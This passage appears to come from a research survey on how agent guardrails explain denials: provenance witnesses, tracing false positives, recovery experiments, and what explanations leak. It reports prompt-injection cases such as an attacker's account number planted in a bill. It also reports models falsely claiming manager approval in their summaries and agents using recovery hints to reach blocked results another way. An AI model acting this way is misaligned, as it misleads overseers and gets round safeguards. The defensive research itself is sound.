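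The developer's version keeps the edges, which auditors also need. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of a company where one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but nothing from the documents may reach the desk. To check whether that rule held, auditors need more than a log of the two actions. They can use a record of what each message was derived from, as long as the software captured every step in between.

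Both displays are proposals, and the published results for existing guardrails give little evidence of whether people would understand either display. Palumbo et al. and Kang et al. measure policy compliance and completed tasks, not how well users understand a block. Summers leaves a thorough usability study of the policy language to future work. In SASY's examples, the agent relays the message to the user and may reword it, so testing the original text wouldn't be enough to show what users learn from a block.

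### Tracing a false positive

Suppose the user complains that the blocked email contained only a delivery date. A developer could use the display as follows:

1. The developer finds that the web page belongs to the company, but the display lists the vendor document as an alternative, so correcting u2 wouldn't lift the block.
2. The developer turns to the facts that every explanation needs. The address really is outside the company, so x is correct. The payroll file was in the model's context when it wrote the email, so d3 is also correct as a record of possible influence.
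3. That leaves s3. The company's data catalogue shows that the file counts as sensitive because it lies in the restricted finance folder. The scanner found no salaries in it, and the file turns out to be an empty payroll form.
4. The developer removes the label from this file in a copy of the saved record and evaluates all the rules again. They no longer derive Deny(a).

The developer could also have removed the whole finance folder from the list of sensitive locations. That would fix this case, but the guardrail would stop protecting the real salary files there. Running the changed rules on earlier records would reveal the difference, because the guardrail would also no longer block actions involving real payroll data.

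Yu and colleagues use a similar replay to find faulty rules before deployment. They apply new rules to recorded runs of an agent that had no guardrail. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a particular tool in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. The replay identifies the suspicious rule, and witnesses for a few of the refused calls could then show which condition is at fault.

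Sometimes a correct explanation doesn't help the agent proceed. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule. The rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. "The user is not authenticated" would correctly explain each block, but the agent would have no permitted way to authenticate the user. A developer's display could detect this problem by checking whether the rules allow any action that supplies the missing fact. Yu and colleagues' compiler finds such rules automatically and repairs or rejects them.

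There may also be no mistake to fix. In another of their tests, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it refuses the payment. An explanation would show that the number comes from the bill, not from a permitted source. The same rule stops an attacker who has put a different account number into the bill, so the company has to decide whether that protection is worth the refused payments.

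### Reasons written by a model

A model guard such as PolicyGuard doesn't need provenance to write an explanation that fits the conversation. It can also recognise a confirmation worded in a way the rule's author didn't expect, whereas FORGE's airline rules search the text for particular phrases. In Kang and colleagues' tests with three agents, PolicyGuard led to the correct refusal in all four trials of each of the 24 airline tasks that required one.

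But a model's written reason for a decision may not be true. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file or paying a refund. Each model worked through ten requests. The seventh was forbidden, for example because a large refund lacked a manager's approval. In half the runs, the third request was a similar refund that had approval, and in the other half it was an ordinary request.

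After correctly paying the approved refund or carrying out a similar exception, all 13 models were more likely to carry out the forbidden request. In the most affected model, the share of runs with a violation rose from 5% to 53%. In their closing summaries, some models then applied the first item's approval to the forbidden one. One reported "2 large refunds over $200 that had manager approval", although only the first did. When the earlier request was an ordinary refund, the same model noticed that the approval was missing and asked the user what to do.

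A rule can prevent this by using the same variable for the refund and the approval:

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, i), ManagerApproval(i).
```

The refund i must be the same in both conditions, so an approval for one refund can't authorise another. If the agent requested the unapproved refund, an explanation computed from the rules would list ManagerApproval for that refund as missing.

Rules can contain the same kind of mistake. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation and don't tie it to a particular reservation. A customer's "yes" to one change could therefore count for another. But the derivation would contain the message that supplied the confirmation, so a reader could see that it concerned a different reservation. The model's summary cites an approval that doesn't exist, so there is no event to check.

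The study is limited evidence about explanations of blocks because the false reasons accompanied actions that the models had carried out. Tian and colleagues also give examples of such reasons without measuring how often they occur. They tested models small enough to run on one graphics card and switched off reasoning mode in the main tests. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, so model guards may also do better when they receive explicit facts.

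Larger models can also reach verdicts that have little to do with the data. DAPLab asked two frontier models whether database queries broke the 50% limit on meals. Each test used ten queries, five of which broke the rule, and accuracy never exceeded 50%. GPT-5.5 did better than the other model only because it rejected every query, including those that followed the rule. Its correct rejections therefore did not depend on whether a query broke the rule, whatever reasons it gave.

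A guardrail could compute a minimal witness from the rules and have a model put it into words. A program could then check that the text names only events in the witness. This check would catch an invented approval, but it would miss a sentence that described the payroll file as untrusted and the web page as secret. For a rule with a fixed structure, filling in a template written by the rule's author avoids both errors.

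## Does explaining a denial help the agent, and what can it give away?

An explanation helps an agent if it leads to a permitted next step that the agent would otherwise have missed. Researchers have begun to test this by blocking agents, with or without a reason, and comparing what happens next. The reasons in these tests are rule names, failed conditions and prepared hints, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations that use query provenance.

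### Feedback against a bare denial

*LEANGUARD* presents a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean. It tests the guardrail on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In the bare-denial condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the feedback condition, it also received the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as an instruction to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted every task once per condition, for 1,390 runs in each.

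| Measure | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Recovered actions | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement (for example, by looking up the customer) and then carried out the action. The rise in the recovery rate is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the rise in completed tasks is not (p = 0.13). Without any guardrail, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks.

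Agents with feedback made 264 fewer blocked calls, partly because they repeated denied actions less, making 1.37 blocked calls per denied action instead of 1.59. They also attempted fewer forbidden actions, which accounts for about 149 of the 264 calls. Perhaps an agent that learns of a rule after one denial avoids breaking it elsewhere. Chance may also have contributed, because two runs of the same task can diverge before any denial.

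Chance also affects the figures for completed tasks. Feedback raised the success rate of four models by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points and lowered that of the largest model from 75.9% to 71.2%. The largest model failed 43 tasks with feedback that it solved with bare denials. In 35 of them, the run with feedback contained no denials, so feedback can't have caused the failure. The gains may also be partly due to chance. Across all models, agents with feedback completed 28 more tasks, but runs with a recovered action account for only ten of those.

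Feedback could also have helped agents break the written policy in ways the formal rules missed. A language-model judge found such violations in 6.5% of runs with feedback and 5.6% of runs with bare denials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

The recovery rate was only 9.1%, in part because many denials left the agent nothing to recover. The table sorts the 1,613 rule-based denials from both conditions by what would have resolved them.

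| Remedy | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set instead of the customer's | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| None, because the agent had already done the action | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| None, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

These denials need different explanations. If the agent had already done the action, a witness would include the earlier successful call, which a general hint wouldn't identify. If an approval is missing, a hint to ask the customer is probably enough.

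When an argument value is wrong, the guardrail can sometimes compute the correction itself. The developers searched for small edits to the call that the rules would accept, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. They found one for 88 of the 252 denials, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. These edits are like the repairs described earlier, but they change the request instead of the record. The developers ran this search after the experiment, so no agent received a correction.

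All five models belong to one family, and a language model played every customer. The results may not carry over to other models or to real customers.

### Full, generic and silent denials

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) compares three kinds of feedback to an agent whose tool call was blocked: a specific reason, the generic message "Tool call denied" and no message. In the paper's guardrail, a language model answers five fixed questions about each tool call, such as whether its arguments fit the user's request. A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a verdict. To compare the kinds of feedback, the researchers chose 70 prompt-injection cases in which the rules had blocked a call and reran them with the model MiniMax-M2.7.

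| Feedback | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tasks completed after a denial | Runs with repeated denials | Later tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% | 56.25% | 4.94 |
| Generic | 52.86% | 0.00% | 32.50% | 70.00% | 4.33 |
| Silent | 50.00% | 2.86% | 34.88% | 76.74% | 5.26 |

The third and fourth percentage columns cover only runs with at least one denial. Agents recovered about as often with no message as with the generic one, which suggests that they benefited from being told the reason for the denial rather than from learning that one had occurred.

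The sample is small, however. Full feedback led to only five more completed tasks than the generic message. The recovery rates were 13 of 40 runs for the generic message and 15 of 43 for silence, and Ma and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. Only two attacks were counted as successful under silent denial, and even those may have been miscounted. In the main experiment with the same model, the benchmark counted six attacks as successful, but in all six the model had only mentioned the attack's target in its reasoning while rejecting it.

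The full feedback is closer to a witness than a rule name is. If a payment goes to an account that the user never mentioned, the feedback can include that account, but a witness would also include the event that supplied it, such as a transaction note written by the attacker.

### Recovery under FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues also used τ²-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and in 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The agent still completed the task in 52 of those airline trials (76%) and 108 of those retail trials (82%). They did not test denials without explanations, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

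The comparison with unguarded agents can't isolate the effect of explaining denials either. For the combinations of airline task and model in which FORGE blocked something, the average success rate was 69.7% with enforcement and 38.6% without. Part of this difference may come from the blocks themselves, because the benchmark checks the final state of the database and a block can prevent a wrong change to it, such as cancelling the wrong booking.

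Whether an agent can finish its task after a denial may depend more on what the rules still permit than on how the denial is worded. In the AgentDojo experiment described earlier, the argument-level policy blocked something in 151 runs without an attack, and the agent completed 36 of them (24%). The context-wide policy blocked something in 287 such runs, and the agent completed only 10 (3%). The two policies blocked different sets of runs, which may explain part of the difference, but the context-wide policy also leaves the agent fewer options. Once the agent has read untrusted content, that policy permits no action with significant effects, so no explanation can direct the agent to one.

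In the drug-safety system, by contrast, agents always had a way to proceed after a denial. When FORGE blocked a query to the FDA database, the feedback included an instruction to call a registration tool until the agent received approval. The agents followed it, and all 15 trials ended with the correct answer.

The vendor email is closer to the context-wide case. The payroll file is already in the agent's context, so any later email will also depend on it. A witness that names the file lets the agent tell the user what went wrong, but the agent can send the email only in a new run where it never opens the file.

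None of these experiments compares a minimal witness with a message written by the rule's author. Researchers could compare them by saving each run at the moment of a denial and continuing it several times, with the author's message, with a minimal witness and with both. Everything before the denial would then be identical, which would remove one source of chance variation. The test should include long runs, where a single sensitive file among hundreds of events is hard to find without a witness.

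### Private details in an explanation

Details that help an agent recover from a denial can also reach people who shouldn't have them. An explanation may disclose protected data, since even a file name can be confidential. It may reveal someone else's message if that message is one of the events behind the block. It may also reveal the policy, including a threshold that an attacker would want to stay below.

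Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant with separate agents for Alex's private life, manager, project team and clients. The manager asks whether Alex is free this week, and the manager's agent passes the question to the personal agent. The first draft of the reply mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with parents and stress about a failed client pitch. A rule against giving reasons blocks it. A full explanation of the block would repeat the private details, so it must not reach the manager.

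FORGE sends its feedback only to the model that wrote the draft and tells it to state only times. On the second attempt, the model sees the rejected draft and the feedback but no longer has the private messages, so it can remove details but can't retrieve new ones. The manager learns only the times Alex is busy and that Friday afternoon is free. This protection depends on a language model that checks the draft for reasons, and that model could miss a reason that is worded unusually.

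### What the verdict reveals

Even without an explanation, the verdict reveals some information. Becker's *Information Flow in Credential Systems* defines what a requester can infer from such decisions. Here, a policy includes both rules and facts, and the requester can see part of it. The requester can also observe the answers to certain requests, sometimes after adding statements of their own.

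Two policies are equivalent for a requester if their visible parts match and every request open to the requester gets the same answer under both. A property Φ of the actual policy A is detectable if

Φ(A′) holds for every policy A′ that is equivalent to A.

If at least one equivalent policy lacks the property, the property is opaque, because the requester can't rule that policy out.

Suppose a user knows the email rules and knows that an email to an outside address depends on an untrusted, non-sensitive vendor document and two internal files, r3 and r6. The user can't see whether the internal files are sensitive. If the guardrail blocks the email, at least one of them must be, so the statement "r3 or r6 is sensitive" is detectable. The statement "r3 is sensitive" is still opaque, because the sensitive file could be r6. If a new run then produces an email that depends only on the vendor document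 and r6, and the guardrail allows it, r6 can't be sensitive. The user can now detect that r3 is sensitive, even though the guardrail explained neither decision.

An explanation that named r3 would have revealed this after the first denial. In Becker's terms, an explanation is another observation, so it can only reduce the number of equivalent policies. Everything that was detectable remains so, and more may become detectable.

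Becker gives the example of a patient who may read an item in a medical record unless it contains confidential information about someone else. The patient may learn little from a denial alone, because it could have several causes, but a truthful explanation would reveal which one applied. Withholding the explanation only in sensitive cases wouldn't help, because a patient who receives reasons for all other denials could infer the cause from the silence.

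Detectability requires certainty, so if the user is 99% sure that r3 is sensitive, its label still counts as opaque, although the company may consider that level of confidence a leak. Becker also provides inference rules that can prove that a series of answers from a Datalog policy reveals a secret, but leaves open whether every such leak can be proved this way.

A simple way to stop verdicts from depending on hidden facts is to evaluate each request using only the facts that the requester may see. Becker points out that this is safe if fewer facts lead to fewer permissions. Deny rules don't meet that condition. If the guardrail ignored s3 because the user may not see the payroll file's label, it would no longer derive the denial, and the email could go out. The guardrail therefore has to use the full record for its verdict and limit only the explanation to what the user may see.

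Research on access control has treated helpful feedback and secrecy as a trade-off for more than twenty years. *KNOW Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) describes a system that tells users how they could obtain access. A separate meta-policy limits what this feedback may reveal about the access policy, and cost functions help select useful suggestions from what remains. An agent guardrail could similarly rank running a scan, which the agent can do itself, ahead of getting a vice president's approval.

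### Separate explanations for each reader

A guardrail can limit disclosure by producing different explanations from the same derivation. For the vendor email, they might contain the following.

| Reader | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | the rule's name and a permitted next step, such as telling the user that the email needs review |
| User | the sources that the user may see, with a case number |
| Developer | the rule and as much of the proof tree as the developer's clearance allows |
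| Auditor with access to the protected log | all input facts, the rules in force and the full derivation |

The agent should receive the least detail, because anything it reads may appear in its next message, including one that an attacker has told it to send. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery hints can also lead agents to get the blocked result another way. So a suggestion should either help the agent satisfy the rule, for example by running a scan or getting approval, or tell it to stop.

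The guardrail should also record its own feedback as an event. Feedback that names the payroll file could lead an agent that has never read the file to repeat the name in a later email. If the event graph contains an edge from the payroll file to the feedback, the HasSecret rules will also cover that email.

Someone has to decide who may see each source in an explanation. Becker argues in *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems* that whoever issues a statement should control who learns of it, because the issuer's confidentiality is at stake. In the vendor email example, the payroll department would make this decision because it owns the file, rather than the author of the email rule.

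The full log can require more clearance than a single explanation. In the earlier clearance example, the explanation through the web page required only confidential clearance, but the full derivation requires secret clearance because it also includes the vendor document. The guardrail can store this derivation once and, when someone requests it, remove the facts above their clearance. Agents don't need access to the log, and in the deployment with Alex's assistant, they can't read the event graph.

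### When every explanation needs the hidden file

Redaction has a cost, which depends on where the hidden fact appears in the how-provenance. The denial of the vendor email has the annotation

x·(u1·d1 + u2·d2)·s3·d3.

If a user is not allowed to know about the vendor document, setting u1 and d1 to 0 leaves x·u2·d2·s3·d3, which still gives a complete explanation through the web page and the payroll file. If the user is not allowed to know about the payroll file, r3, setting s3 and d3 to 0 makes the whole expression 0. Every derivation uses that file, so hiding it leaves no complete explanation.

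The guardrail can still give a partial one by setting s3 and d3 to 1 instead. The result is x·u1·d1 + x·u2·d2, and the message might read:

> The guardrail stopped this email because the recipient is outside the company and the agent had read outside material (a web page and a vendor document). Another condition applied, but you do not have permission to see it. You can request a review by quoting case 4127.

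The user can't verify this message, because the visible facts lead to Tainted(a) but not to Deny(a). The message doesn't fully protect the secret either. If the rules are public and only this one can block an email, the user can infer from the verdict that the email depends on sensitive data. If the agent opened only one internal file, the user can also guess which one. A vaguer message would reveal less only if several rules could have blocked the email.

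Redaction also makes mistakes harder to find. In the earlier false positive, the developer discovered that the supposed payroll file was an empty form. A user who can't see the file or its label can't raise that objection, so the case number must lead to someone with enough clearance to check the file.

If the guardrail hides the vendor document, the user may repeat the task without the web page and be blocked again, as can happen with any explanation that shows only one witness. The second denial reveals that the email depends on another untrusted source. The guardrail could prevent this failed attempt by mentioning a hidden alternative in the first message, but that would reveal the source's existence sooner.
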